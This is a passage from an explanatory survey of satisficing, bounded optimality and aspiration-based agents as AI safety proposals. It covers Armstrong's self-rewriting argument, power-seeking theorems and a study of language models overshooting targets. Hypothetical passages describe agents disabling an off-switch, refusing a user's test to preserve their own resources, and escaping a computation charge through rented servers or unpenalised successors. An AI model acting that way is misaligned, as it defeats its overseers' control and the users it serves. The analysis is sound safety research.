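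Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that the threshold problem becomes undecidable with an infinite horizon. An agent that sees nothing can only follow a fixed sequence of actions, which can encode the steps of a computer program. The hidden part of the environment can test at random whether the steps are correct, so that a sequence earns enough reward only if it describes a run that halts. A general method for the threshold problem would therefore solve the halting problem. The theorem also applies to the safety question of whether some policy avoids a bad state with more than a given probability.

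Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, extend the analysis to robust models, where the designers know the probabilities only within certain ranges and an adversary picks the worst values. They prove that these models are equivalent to games against an opponent, and derive what a program can decide about expected reward under partial observation:

| Objective | Threshold problem |
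|---|---|
| Total reward over a finite horizon | Decidable, but PSPACE-hard |
| Discounted reward over an infinite horizon | Undecidable, but a program can approximate the best value to any precision |
| Total reward over an infinite horizon | Undecidable |
| Long-run average reward | Undecidable |

In the discounted case, a close enough approximation of the best value answers the threshold question unless that value exactly equals the threshold. All of the undecidability therefore lies in exact ties, which an ε-optimal agent can again ignore, though it may still need a great deal of computation.

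Without discounting, distant rewards can matter as much as immediate ones, so looking a fixed number of steps ahead does not bound the error. Madani, Hanks and Condon showed that their undecidability result extends to approximation in this setting.

Robust planning is much easier if the agent can see the state. Suppose the van's daily probability of wear may be anything from 40% to 60%. The adversary chooses 60%, and the best guaranteed value falls from 25 to 23.6. Latha and colleagues prove that planning in such models is at least as hard as solving simple stochastic games. When they wrote in October 2026, nobody knew a polynomial-time algorithm for those games. Kalai lists a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information among the results of November. That makes robust planning for expected discounted reward tractable too, but no algorithm can solve the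 undecidable problems.

### When good enough is cheap

In an MDP whose states the agent can see, an agent that only has to reach a threshold of expected reward has no computational advantage, because the optimum is just as easy to find. If the agent must instead have a 95% chance of staying on budget, its problem can be much harder than maximizing expected reward. A company that switched to such an agent could pay more for computation.

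The task takes little computation again when the threshold has some slack, such as the 1% overrun for the project or the margin ε in a discounted POMDP. Two proposed designs for safer agents also avoid the computationally hard kind of requirement. Quantilizing in an MDP takes polynomial time, and agents with aspiration intervals aim for an expected reward within a set range.

The barrier argument is weaker. When the states are few enough to list and the agent can observe them, linear programming finds the policy that maximizes a flawed reward, however harmful that policy is. Partial observation makes exact planning harder, but with discounting an agent can still get as close to the maximum of that reward as its computing power allows.

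The safer goal may even be the harder one to compute. Designers who want to keep total exposure to some hazard below a limit in 99.9% of cases face a PSPACE-hard problem, while an agent that ignores the limit and maximizes its expected reward only has to solve a linear program.

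## Bounded optimality: the best program for a limited machine

The planning results measure the time it takes to find a plan but leave that time out of the plan's value. In practice, time passes while an agent thinks. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the best program that its machine can run in its environment, where a program's score includes the effects of slow thinking. Such an agent often accepts a good-enough option, but only because searching further would lower its expected score.

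### The cost of thinking

The British statistician I. J. Good observed in 1952 that the rules of rational behaviour take time and effort to apply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts. The decision theorist Leonard Savage later gave the example of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. Standard theory would require that person to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage suspected that a theory that accounted for the time and effort of thinking would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

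In 1971, Good distinguished type I rationality, which maximizes expected utility, from type II rationality, which maximizes it after accounting for the time and effort that deliberation takes. Many economists adopted a similar view, that a satisficer is a maximizer when all the constraints are considered.

*Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) applied this thinking to medical software and used the term "bounded optimality". In its example, a patient in intensive care is struggling to breathe, and a program must estimate the probability of a condition before deciding on a costly treatment. More computation makes the estimate more precise, but the patient is getting worse in the meantime.

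Suppose an estimate is worth 0.5 after one minute of computation, 0.8 after two and 0.9 after three, and each minute of delay removes 20% of its remaining value. The net values are then 0.40, 0.51 and 0.46, so the program should act after two minutes. If the patient is deteriorating and each minute removes half the remaining value, the program should act after one minute. In an emergency, a quick, rough method can be better than a slower, more precise one, and a stored rule that needs almost no computation may be better still.

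A bounded-optimal system, in Horvitz's sense, picks the available method with the highest value after accounting for the resources that method uses. Horvitz also points out that if such a system responds smoothly to extra resources, it chooses the optimal action once it has enough of them for a complete analysis.

### Why a proof of optimality costs extra

An algorithm that guarantees the shortest path must find a path and verify that no shorter one exists. In the late-1980s paper *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions*, Hansson and Mayer argue that the verification is usually what makes the task exponential.

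In a maze where every path passes 30 junctions, with two ways to go at each, a lucky guesser examines only 30 steps, while checking every path takes more than two billion. Good estimates of the remaining distance let an algorithm skip large parts of the maze, but the number of steps it examines typically still grows exponentially as the paths get longer. When Hansson and Mayer wrote, the best algorithms needed hours to find a provably shortest solution to the Fifteen Puzzle, a children's toy with sliding tiles.

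Hansson and Mayer conclude that an algorithm can guarantee the best combination of path length and computing time only if it has the answer in advance. The algorithm has to examine the steps on the path it reports. It can't examine any others, because an algorithm that went straight to the same path would take less time and so provide a better solution. But an algorithm that has examined nothing else has no evidence that its path is the shortest.

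They compare this to a general choosing which of two colonels should write a battle plan. One can write a brilliant plan in three days, and the other can write a riskier one in three hours. If both plans already existed, the general would almost certainly take the brilliant one, but when time is short, the quick colonel may be the better choice.

### The formal definition

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), turn this choice of planner into a definition. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

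l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), taken over all programs l in L_M.

Here M is the machine, L_M is the finite set of programs it can run, and E is a set of environments with a probability for each. V(l, M, E) is the expected value, under the designers' utility function, of everything that happens when M runs program l in those environments. "Argmax" selects the program with the highest expected value.

In tournament chess, a program that searches to the end of the game would eventually find the right move, but it would lose on time long before that. A perfectly rational player would always find the best move in time, and Russell and Subramanian hold that no program on a personal computer can do this. But a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs (the number has about 20 million digits), so at least one of them has the best expected results. Any such program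 is bounded-optimal, although nobody has identified one.

### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian work out the best program for a simulated mail sorter. The sorter must read the zip code on each letter and send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. Its program is a sequence of procedures, such as neural networks of different sizes. Larger networks are more accurate but take longer. When time runs out, the sorter uses the answer from the most accurate network that has finished, or rejects the letter if none has.

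As a simplified example, suppose the gap between letters is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 seconds. A fast network takes 2 seconds and reads 60% of zip codes correctly, while a slow one takes 6 seconds and reads 90% correctly.

| Program | Letters sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Fast network only | 0.8 × 60% = 48% |
| Slow network only | 0.4 × 90% = 36% |
| Fast network, then slow | 0.6 × 60% + 0.2 × 90% = 54% |

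In the last program, the fast network finishes after 2 seconds and the slow one after 8. The sorter therefore has a rough answer if the gap between letters is 2 to 8 seconds, and a good one if it is longer. If letters arrived exactly every 7 seconds, the slow network alone would be best. Russell and Subramanian prove that with a known deadline, the best program is the most accurate single procedure that finishes in time.

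Their simulation used 40 networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. The search can be limited to sequences that run networks in order of increasing accuracy, but there are about a trillion of these. A method that builds long sequences from the best shorter ones needs only about 1.3 million steps to find the optimal sequence. At the sorter's best speed, around six letters a minute, this sequence performed about 7% better than the best single network, with no extra computing power. Its advantage grew as letters arrived less regularly.

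### Allowing a faster machine

Finding the exact best program is probably much harder for more complex agents, and a small change in hardware could change the answer. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l meets it if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every other program l′ and every level of complexity n above n₀,

V\*(l, kM, n) ≥ V\*(l′, M, n).

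V\* is the lowest value the program achieves in any environment of complexity n, and kM is the same machine made k times faster. The program therefore needs at most a constant-factor increase in speed to do as well as any other program. Computer scientists similarly ignore constant factors when they say that sorting n items takes about n log n steps.

This slack lets a single program work for all deadlines. The program runs the best procedure for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on. Suppose the deadline turns out to be five seconds. The eight-second procedure is at least as good as anything that finishes in five, and the first four procedures take at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds. A machine four times faster finishes them in less than four seconds. The same calculation works for any deadline, so k = 4 is enough.

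If delay reduces a result's value at a constant rate and there is no deadline, the program also needs a rule for when to stop. Russell and Subramanian give it an aspiration level, and it stops at the first procedure whose quality reaches that level. This is a satisficing rule, but setting the level requires knowing how good a result the best program would achieve at that rate.

### Deciding how long to decide

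Choosing the best program is itself an optimization problem and takes computation. An agent that tries to meet Good's type II standard at every decision therefore faces a regress. It has to decide how long to think about the decision, then how long to spend deciding that, and so on.

*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) studies the second step of this regress for a common type of Markov decision process. If a polynomial-time program can solve the planning problem, then deciding optimally how long to plan also takes only polynomial time. But this decision is appreciably harder than the planning itself, so the agent must also decide how to divide its time between the two. Other versions of the problem are intractable. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003) proves that dividing deliberation time among several possible actions is NP-hard, even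 if each action is extremely simple to evaluate.

The philosopher Jon Elster proposed satisficing as a way to end the regress, since an agent could stop at some level and do something satisfactory. Thorstad, in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (2022), objects that a satisficer still needs a threshold, an order in which to examine the options and a rule for adjusting the threshold. The satisficer can deliberate about each of these, so the regress continues.

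Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by judging the program instead of each decision about how long to think. The mail sorter never calculates how long to spend on a letter, because its designers settled this before the first letter arrived. Their calculation is also spread over every later letter, so it adds very little computation per letter. Horvitz's cruder solution caps the effort a system spends choosing its methods.

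This ends the regress for the agent but not for its designers, who still have to decide how long to look for a better program. For the mail sorter, the search takes only 1.3 million steps, which is trivial. For chess, nobody can search all the programs that fit in eight megabytes, so the designers have to settle for one that seems good enough. The definition specifies which program is best, but not how to find it. An agent that can rewrite its own program faces the regress again, because the search uses up its own running time.

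### A satisficing threshold from search costs

In a simple case, we can calculate exactly how the effort of thinking leads to satisficing. The blog post *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* describes a machine that sells tickets at a price c, each printed with a random number between 0 and 1. A player can buy any number of tickets and then cash in the best one. The tickets stand for options that an agent evaluates, and c stands for the effort of evaluating one.

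Suppose the best ticket so far is worth x:

1. The next ticket beats it with probability 1 − x.
2. If it does, the average improvement is (1 − x)/2.
3. The expected gain from one more ticket is therefore (1 − x)²/2.
4. The player should stop when this is no more than c, which means when x is at least 1 − √(2c).

Looking one ticket ahead is enough. The best ticket so far never gets worse, so if another ticket isn't worth its price now, it never will be.

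At c = 0.02, the threshold is 0.8. One ticket in five passes, so the player buys five on average. The winning ticket is worth 0.9 on average and the tickets cost 0.1 in total on average, which leaves 0.8. At c = 0.0002, the threshold is 0.98, and the player buys 50 tickets and nets 0.98 on average. If c exceeds 0.5, even the first ticket isn't worth buying.

To an observer, the player looks like a satisficer with a fixed standard until the price changes. A satisficer with a standard of 0.8 would then keep that standard, while this player recalculates it.

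People's choices can be misleading for the same reason. In one of Thorstad's examples, someone books the first hotel room that costs less than $150, lies within five miles of a conference and meets a few other standards. An AI system that assumed perfect rationality might conclude that this person wouldn't prefer an excellent $100 room six miles away. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) notes that some recent alignment proposals include the effort of thinking in their models of people because human cognitive abilities are limited.

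### What happens when computation gets cheaper

Suppose the numbers on the tickets are proxy scores, and every option that scores above 0.95 is harmful because it exploits an error in the proxy. An option picked at random is then harmful 5% of the time. The searching agent does worse:

| Cost per option | Threshold | Average number of options evaluated | Chance that the chosen option is harmful |
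|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 2 | 10% |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 25% |
| 0.00125 | 0.95 | 20 | 100% |
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 100% |

Between the second row and the third, computation becomes 16 times cheaper and the agent goes from usually harmless to always harmful, though its program and goal stay the same. The exact figures depend on the assumption that harmful options score at the very top of the scale. If they were spread evenly over all scores, extra search would not make the agent more likely to choose one.

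The barrier argument, that computational limits keep agents away from harmful optima, therefore holds here only while computation is scarce. The cost argument requires good-enough agents to compete with optimizers. A bounded-optimal agent can compete, since by definition no other program on the same machine has a higher expected value, but it can do so because it is itself an optimizer.

The definition doesn't mention harm either, and V measures whatever the designers wrote down. In the small mail sorter, the program that runs the fast network and then the slow one sends 26% of letters to the wrong place. If a rejected letter counts as zero, this program is the best of the three only when each misdelivery cancels less than about 82% of the benefit of a correct delivery. If each misdelivery cancels the benefit of two correct deliveries, it is better to run the slow network alone and reject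 every letter it doesn't finish, which misdelivers only 4% of letters. Designers who forgot to count misdeliveries would get the first program and could prove that it is optimal under their V.

Tight resources do not guarantee cautious behaviour either. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) analyses agents that may have to stop when their resources run out. The pressure to survive changes how much risk a rational agent will take, which can bring it into conflict with the people it works for. An agent with $10 left might refuse to run a $9 test that its user badly wants, because it could not continue afterwards.

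### Charging an agent for its thinking

Designers could respond by deliberately keeping the agent's penalty for computation high. The blog post proposes including this penalty in the agent's utility function. If evaluating an option actually uses resources worth 0.0002 but the agent's penalty is 0.02, its threshold stays at 0.8. Measured by the proxy, users get about 8% less than they would from an agent with a penalty of 0.0002, but that loss may be worth accepting to avoid the options with the highest proxy scores.

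The post suggests that this mildness might last, because the agent already maximizes its own utility and so may have no reason to turn itself into a different kind of agent. The charge might also make itself somewhat harder to evade, because an agent that takes the first good-enough option is less likely to find a way around the charge than one that searches for the best option.

The penalty on computation applies to all thinking, including any that would reveal a harmful side effect. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026), which measures how far agents exceed the effort a task needs, makes the related point that an efficient agent uses the least effort that still meets a reliability target, which doesn't always mean doing less. Designers could similarly require certain safety checks however much computation they take, but they would have to know which checks matter.

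A more serious problem arises if the agent can acquire more computation. Suppose its costs are real, such as electricity or time, and new hardware would lower the cost per option from 0.02 to 0.0002. The agent's net value per decision would then rise from 0.8 to 0.98. Over the next 1,000 decisions, the hardware would be worth up to 180, which is what the agent earns from 225 decisions at the old cost. High computing costs thus give the agent a strong motive to obtain cheaper computation, and its threshold rises if it succeeds.

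A fixed penalty per operation removes the benefit of faster hardware, but the agent can still raise the threshold by finding a search method that needs fewer operations per option. The agent might also move its computation somewhere the penalty doesn't apply, such as a rented server or a successor it builds without the penalty.

Suppose one option in 1,000 is an escape of this kind and always passes the threshold. An agent that evaluates five options on average will choose an escape in about 0.5% of its decisions. The chance that it has escaped is 39% after 100 decisions and more than 99% after 1,000. Once it has escaped, the charge no longer restrains it. A partial escape can also lead to a complete one, because a lower charge for thinking lets the agent search more thoroughly for further ways out. The post's author does not expect a straightforward version of the idea to keep real agents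 reliably mild.

Even these odds may be too favourable, because they assume the agent finds escapes only by chance. An agent that knows about cloud computing could think of renting a server straight away. Managing resources is also a normal part of an AI agent's work. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes agents as continuously deciding how much computation, money and human attention to spend on choosing an action. A charge for thinking is more likely to work for an agent that makes few decisions and cannot buy or borrow computation, but then much of the safety comes from those restrictions.

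## Satisficing agents: instability, power-seeking and a proposed repair

A bounded-optimal agent stops searching when further search isn't worth the computation. A plain satisficer stops when it finds an option that meets its threshold, even if that option is extreme. It may therefore meet the threshold by turning itself into a maximizer or building one.

### Armstrong's argument

Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, made this point with an agent that values every paperclip equally and accepts any plan whose expected number of paperclips is at least nine. It is satisfied once it is 90% sure it has built ten, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. A maximizer would go on to turn everything within reach into more paperclips.

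Now suppose the agent can rewrite its own program. The argument has three steps:

1. Whenever a maximizer and a satisficer with the same utility function would decide differently, the maximizer's decision has at least as high an expected utility.
2. So if the satisficer has a plan that reaches nine, letting a maximizer carry out that plan reaches nine as well.
3. If the plan is complicated and the rewrite is simple, the rewrite is the easier way to reach the threshold.

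The word "want" in the title is a little strong, because a satisficer whose current plan already reaches nine has no reason either to rewrite itself or to avoid doing so. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximizers unless designers find very good rules against this kind of self-rewriting.

The first step does not account for computing time, and a maximizer that never finishes its calculation could do worse than a satisficer. But practical optimizers search hard and stop in time, and a successor like that is enough for the argument.

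One commenter on the post, BruceyB, described a case where the rewrite is the only acceptable option. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of nine paperclips, appears on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can accept nine or refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5. A maximizer would refuse them, which raises the expected total to 9, so Sally can reach her threshold only by becoming a maximizer before the toss.

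Sally's problem arises because she applies the threshold to each decision separately. If she chose a whole policy in advance, she could decide then to refuse the nine and would not need to rewrite anything. A maximizer would do the same, and the two kinds of agent can't differ when the threshold equals the best achievable value, as it does here.

Armstrong also considered an agent that must never let its expected utility fall below the threshold. He expected it to blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the threshold, because its expected utility could not fall without new information.

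### Three designs with one name

The word "satisficer" covers at least three designs. The first accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set threshold, as Armstrong's agent does. The second maximizes a utility function that stops rising at that threshold. The third maximizes the probability of reaching the threshold. In the plans below, a failed attempt produces nothing.

| Plan | Expected paperclips | Expected paperclips, counting at most nine | Chance of at least nine |
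|---|---|---|---|
| Build ten, with a 90% chance of success | 9 | 8.1 | 90% |
| Build ten, then check and repair until success is 99.99% certain | 9.999 | 8.9991 | 99.99% |
| Build eight for certain | 8 | 8 | 0% |
| Take a one-in-a-million chance of ten million | 10 | 0.000009 | 0.0001% |

Armstrong's satisficer accepts every plan except the eight certain paperclips. That includes the gamble, which almost certainly produces nothing.

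The other two designs reject the gamble and choose the plan with the checks. Both are maximizers whose utility has a ceiling, and they always have a reason to spend more resources on raising the probability of success from 99.99% to 99.999%. Armstrong pictures such an agent obsessively counting the paperclips it already has. His argument about self-rewriting applies only to the first design, because the other two are already maximizers.

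The second and third designs choose differently when no option is nearly certain to reach the target. If the choice is between eight paperclips for certain and an even chance of ten or none, an agent whose utility is capped at nine takes the eight, because their expected utility is 8 and the gamble's is 4.5. An agent that maximizes its chance of reaching nine takes the gamble, because eight paperclips would fall short.

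### Which acceptable option?

A maximizer rarely faces an exact tie between its best options, but a satisficer usually has many acceptable options that its threshold doesn't rank. The satisficer's behaviour then depends on the order in which its program happens to examine them.

Suppose three agents have the same utility function and the same threshold of nine paperclips. Each can reach the threshold by running a small machine for an hour, ordering a box from a shop, or starting a program that makes as many paperclips as it can. An agent that examines the cheapest plans first might run the machine. One that starts with the plans that need the least of its own time might order the box. One that starts with the plans that have the shortest descriptions might well start the program, because "as many as you can" leaves out all the details.

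This hardly mattered in Simon's house sale, because the seller didn't control the order in which buyers arrived and the worst outcome was selling for too little money. An agent that generates its own options may find some that are far worse, and its designers have chosen a search order whether or not they thought about it.

### When a maximizer is the cheapest plan

An agent might naturally try the plans that need the least effort first. Whether this leads it to a maximizer depends on the task. The caterer's method for pleasing 7/8 of the guests fits in a few lines of code, so an agent that has to please 85% has no reason to build a maximizer. If it has to please 95%, we know of no fast method that works at every banquet where 95% is possible, so the obvious plan is to hand the problem to a powerful general-purpose solver.

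A solver that only prints a menu is harmless, but a successor that acts in the world may not be, and it won't necessarily stop when its maker's threshold is met. One commenter on Armstrong's post thought the more realistic danger was that a satisficer would build a helper to gather resources, then leave it running unsupervised once the satisficer had reached its own threshold.

Whether an agent delegates can depend on whose steps it counts. Suppose the direct plan takes the agent 1,000 steps, while starting a successor takes 10 and the successor then takes a million. An agent that counts only its own steps will delegate, but one that also counts the successor's steps will do the job itself. AI agents can already start other agents with a one-sentence instruction, so starting a successor can take very few steps.

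This complicates the argument that a preference for low effort limits what an agent does. The preference has that effect only if the measure of effort includes everything the agent sets in motion.

### Power-seeking by counting

Even a satisficer that never rewrites itself might tend to seek power. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended an earlier result by Turner and others about optimal policies, proving a theorem that covers maximizers, satisficers and several other kinds of agent.

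The theorem compares how often a decision rule favours a small set of outcomes A and a larger set B when the agent's goals are shuffled, meaning that the same utilities go to different outcomes. A rule is retargetable from A to B if, whenever it favours A, some swap of utilities makes it favour B. If n different swaps do this, and they never lead to the same result twice, then at least n times as many shuffles make the rule favour B as make it favour A.

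Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. The player can run into a ghost and die, or stay alive and reach either a cherry or an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. They define a satisficer as an agent that picks with equal probability among the outcomes that reach its threshold.

With a threshold of 3, the outcomes worth 10 and 5 pass. If death is worth 0, both fruits pass and the agent certainly survives. This happens in two of the six shuffles. In the other four, death and one fruit pass, so the agent survives with probability 1/2. The same calculation works for other thresholds:

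| Threshold | Shuffles that favour survival | Ties | Shuffles that favour death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, at least twice as many shuffles favour survival as favour death, as the theorem requires with n = 2. If there were 500 ways to survive and one way to die, the ratio would be at least 500. This is linked to power because an agent usually has to stay switched on, and often has to control resources, to keep many outcomes within reach.

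The theorem assumes a symmetry. B must contain n copies of A, and each swap that turns A into one of these copies must leave the agent's full list of options unchanged. In the Pac-Man example, swapping the ghost and the cherry leaves the same three options. But suppose that going for the cherry carries a 10% risk of meeting the ghost instead. The swap turns this option into a 90% chance of the ghost and a 10% chance of the cherry, which isn't on the list. Swapping the ghost and the apple also produces an option that isn't on the list, so the theorem no longer applies.

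### What the counting leaves open

In all three rows of the table, the average chance of survival over the six shuffles is 2/3. An agent that ignored its utilities and picked one of the three outcomes at random would also survive with probability 2/3. Turner and Tadepalli prove the same tendency for agents that minimize their utility. The theorem therefore shows that lowering the threshold gives no protection against the effect of powerful outcomes far outnumbering powerless ones. It doesn't show that satisficers work out that power is useful.

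The results also depend heavily on the assumption of a random pick. Suppose the satisficer always considers death first and chooses it if it meets the threshold. It then dies in four of the six shuffles with a threshold of 3, and in all of them with a threshold of 0. Designers could use this by putting "shut down" first in the search order. But that helps only when shutting down meets the threshold, which it doesn't for an agent that still has nine paperclips to make.

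The result also depends on whether rewards attach to first actions or to later outcomes. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts with five possible actions, and Turner and Tadepalli suppose that it will die unless it climbs down a ladder. Most shuffles of rewards over first actions favour one of the other four, so the player dies, but most shuffles over later outcomes favour climbing down. They consider the second case more worrying and more relevant, because a useful agent is one that people can direct towards many different outcomes.

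In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) questions what should be counted. He targets the earlier theorem about optimal policies but expects many of his objections to apply to its extensions. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, most shuffles favour going there. Either this is an easy solution to the problem, or a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike. In the second case, the number of states on each side is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and the expectation that it would avoid shutdown was based on that number.

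Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Someone might help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Three quarters of the ways to shuffle that person's values over these four outcomes favour a crime, but this doesn't make a crime likely, because upbringing doesn't produce values at random, and neither does training an AI agent.

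This objection seems right, because a count of shuffles becomes a probability only with an account of how training produces goals, and the theorem has none. But training errors can be dangerous without being random. In the stepping-stone example, a standard way of learning rewards from human choices went wrong in a predictable direction. Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't prove that anyone will build power-seeking agents. They add that the results aren't a concern if the agent's goals match human interests, and don't apply if its decisions aren't retargetable.

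### Aiming for a range

A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested an agent that wants its expected number of paperclips to lie between 8 and 11. This agent has a reason not to become a maximizer, which would overshoot that range. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, developed a planning algorithm along these lines in a project led by Jobst Heitzig. The algorithm works in Markov decision processes where no state can occur twice. The designers give the agent an aspiration, a range for the expected total of some quantity.

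Suppose an agent has two days and an aspiration of 9 to 11 paperclips. On the first day it can do nothing, run a small machine that makes 4, or run a large machine that makes 20. On the second day it can make any number up to a limit, which is 4 or 12 with equal probability, depending on a delivery of wire. The agent begins by working out the lowest and highest expected totals after each choice:

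| First day | Lowest expected total | Highest expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 8 |
| Small machine | 4 | 12 |
| Large machine | 20 | 28 |

The algorithm lets the agent pick its first candidate action freely. If it picks the small machine, the range from 9 to 11 already fits between 4 and 12. The middle of the aspiration, 10, lies three quarters of the way from 4 to 12, so on the second day the agent aims three quarters of the way from zero to the limit. That means 3 more paperclips if the limit is 4, and 9 more if it is 12. The total is then 7 or 13, with an average of 10. The agent may deviate by one paperclip in either direction on the second day, and the expected total still lies between 9 and 11. With more days, it would pass on a new aspiration in the same way after every step.

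If the agent picks the large machine, it has to raise its aspiration to between 20 and 22, so it needs another option with a lower aspiration to offset this. Doing nothing on the first day allows an aspiration of 6 to 8. The agent can bring the expected total back to between 9 and 11 by running the large machine with probability 3/14 and doing nothing with probability 11/14.

The upper limit separates this agent from a satisficer. If the aspiration were "at least 9", the agent could run the large machine every time and then make as many more paperclips as possible, for an expected total of 28. With the upper limit, it can't simply hand the job to a paperclip maximizer. Dima and colleagues add that an agent that starts with only a lower limit can acquire an upper one later, because the algorithm shifts and shrinks aspirations as it passes them on.

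But the limits apply to the expected total, so a single run can exceed them. The policy with the large machine makes at least 20 paperclips, almost double the upper limit, in 3 runs out of 14. The agent could even start a maximizer with probability 5/14 and otherwise make nothing, and still stay within the limits, because the expected total would be 5/14 × 28 = 10. The upper limit alone therefore doesn't fully solve Armstrong's problem.

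### Choosing among acceptable actions

Because many policies satisfy an aspiration, the agent can use other criteria to choose among them. Dima and colleagues suggest several:

- **Low variance.** The agent prefers actions after which the total will probably be close to its expected value. This counts against the large machine.
- **Low disordering potential.** The agent avoids states from which it could make the future very unpredictable, if it malfunctioned or tried to.
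- **Closeness to a default policy.** The agent prefers to act as people do in similar tasks.

Disordering potential is the largest entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability, that the agent could give to the future course of events. In a world without chance events, it is the logarithm of the number of possible futures. An agent that follows this criterion would rather be in a state with ten possible futures than in one with 10,000, which is the opposite of keeping its options open. Turner and Tadepalli's result for satisficers doesn't cover such an agent, because its choice depends on more than the utilities of the outcomes.

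Dima and colleagues advise against minimizing any of these scores outright, since each is another proxy that an agent could over-optimize. They propose choosing actions at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(−βg), where g is the action's combined risk score and β sets how strongly the choice favors low scores. With β = 1, an action with a score of 1 is about 7.4 times as likely to be chosen as one with a score of 3.

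The counting problem can recur here. If one safe action scores 1 and a hundred risky ones each score 3, the agent takes a risky action 93% of the time. A larger β fixes this example but brings the agent closer to strict minimization.

### The price of knowing the range

The algorithm is fast if the designers can list all the states. Its preparation time is proportional to the number of possible combinations of state, action and next state. Each decision then takes time proportional to the number of actions, regardless of the number of states.

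With a single quantity, however, the preparation consists of finding the policies with the highest and lowest expected totals. The design therefore does all the planning that a maximizer would do, including finding a maximizing policy that the agent isn't supposed to follow, and then plans again to find the lowest total. This doesn't support the idea that good-enough agents have a computational advantage.

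This problem may be avoidable, because the guarantee doesn't depend on using the extremes. It holds for any two fixed reference policies if one has an expected total below the target and the other has one above it. In the paperclip example, "do nothing" and "use the large machine, then stop" would be enough, with expected totals of 0 and 20. When the best policy is too hard to compute, a rule of thumb whose expected total exceeds the target could serve as the upper policy. The agent would still have to estimate how well both policies do from each state it reaches.

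Dima and colleagues also allow several quantities at once. Their example is an order for ten apples or oranges, in any combination, at no more than one euro each. A quantity can also be the probability of ending in a certain kind of state, so designers could require a success rate of at least 90% and a crash rate of at most 1%. With d quantities, the agent needs d + 1 reference policies whose expected totals surround the target.

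The researchers could not prove a bound on how long it takes to find these policies. In their experiments with random worlds, the number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to d, the number of quantities. If the attempts were scattered evenly in all directions around the target, the expected number of attempts would be 2d + 1, or 21 for ten quantities.

### Can a modest goal still cause conflict?

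An agent with a modest goal still needs some resources, and it still fails if someone switches it off too early. Suppose an agent's threshold is nine paperclips and its plan yields 9.5. If there is a 10% chance that the operators will switch it off before it makes any, the expected total drops to 8.55, which is below the threshold. The agent could fix this by disabling the switch or by choosing a plan that yields 10.5, since 0.9 × 10.5 = 9.45. An agent that can easily exceed its threshold can therefore meet it without disabling the switch, but one that is already near the limit of what it can do may not be able to.

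The usual reply is that a modest goal requires only modest power. Thorstad distinguishes between finding power useful, pursuing it, and pursuing it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money is useful for most people's goals, but few of them would rob a bank to get it. One commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that a satisficer might make small requests that people are likely to grant, because an attempt to take over the world would provoke resistance.

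Both replies have limits. Thorstad's reason for not robbing a bank is that he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A paperclip satisficer has no such scruples unless someone builds them in, and then the scruples protect people rather than the threshold. The strategic reply works only while people are strong enough to resist and the agent has an easy peaceful plan. A low threshold makes such a plan more likely to exist, but the agent must also find it before it finds a hostile one.

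### Do language models stop at a target?

All these designs assume that the agent reliably applies its own stopping rule. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models do this when the target appears only in their instructions and feedback. It used two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in four simple text simulations. Each model played ten runs of 100 steps and saw the full history of its actions and rewards at every step.

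In one simulation, each model had to keep a simulated bodily level near a target. At each step it chose how many units to consume, and the level also changed randomly by between −5 and +3. Each unit consumed earned one point. If the level strayed more than 10 from the target, the model lost ten points per unit of deviation. Both models mostly kept the level near the target.

The models often failed when there were two independent quantities, each with a target of 100. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to their targets for 41 steps, then let the second climb to 232 above its target. In another, it began increasing its consumption of the second quantity by five units at nearly every step. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units per step, and the level was 10,984 above the target.

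A third simulation had no upper target. The model could harvest up to ten units per step and divide them between two stocks. The larger a stock was, the smaller the reward for adding to it. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten units into the first stock at every step from step 11 onwards. The stocks ended at 1,076 and 154, whereas an even split would have brought both to about 615. Adding a sentence about the benefit of balance to the instructions improved the results, but some runs still failed. In the fourth simulation, where a resource regrew after each harvest, Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much and GPT-4o mini too little.

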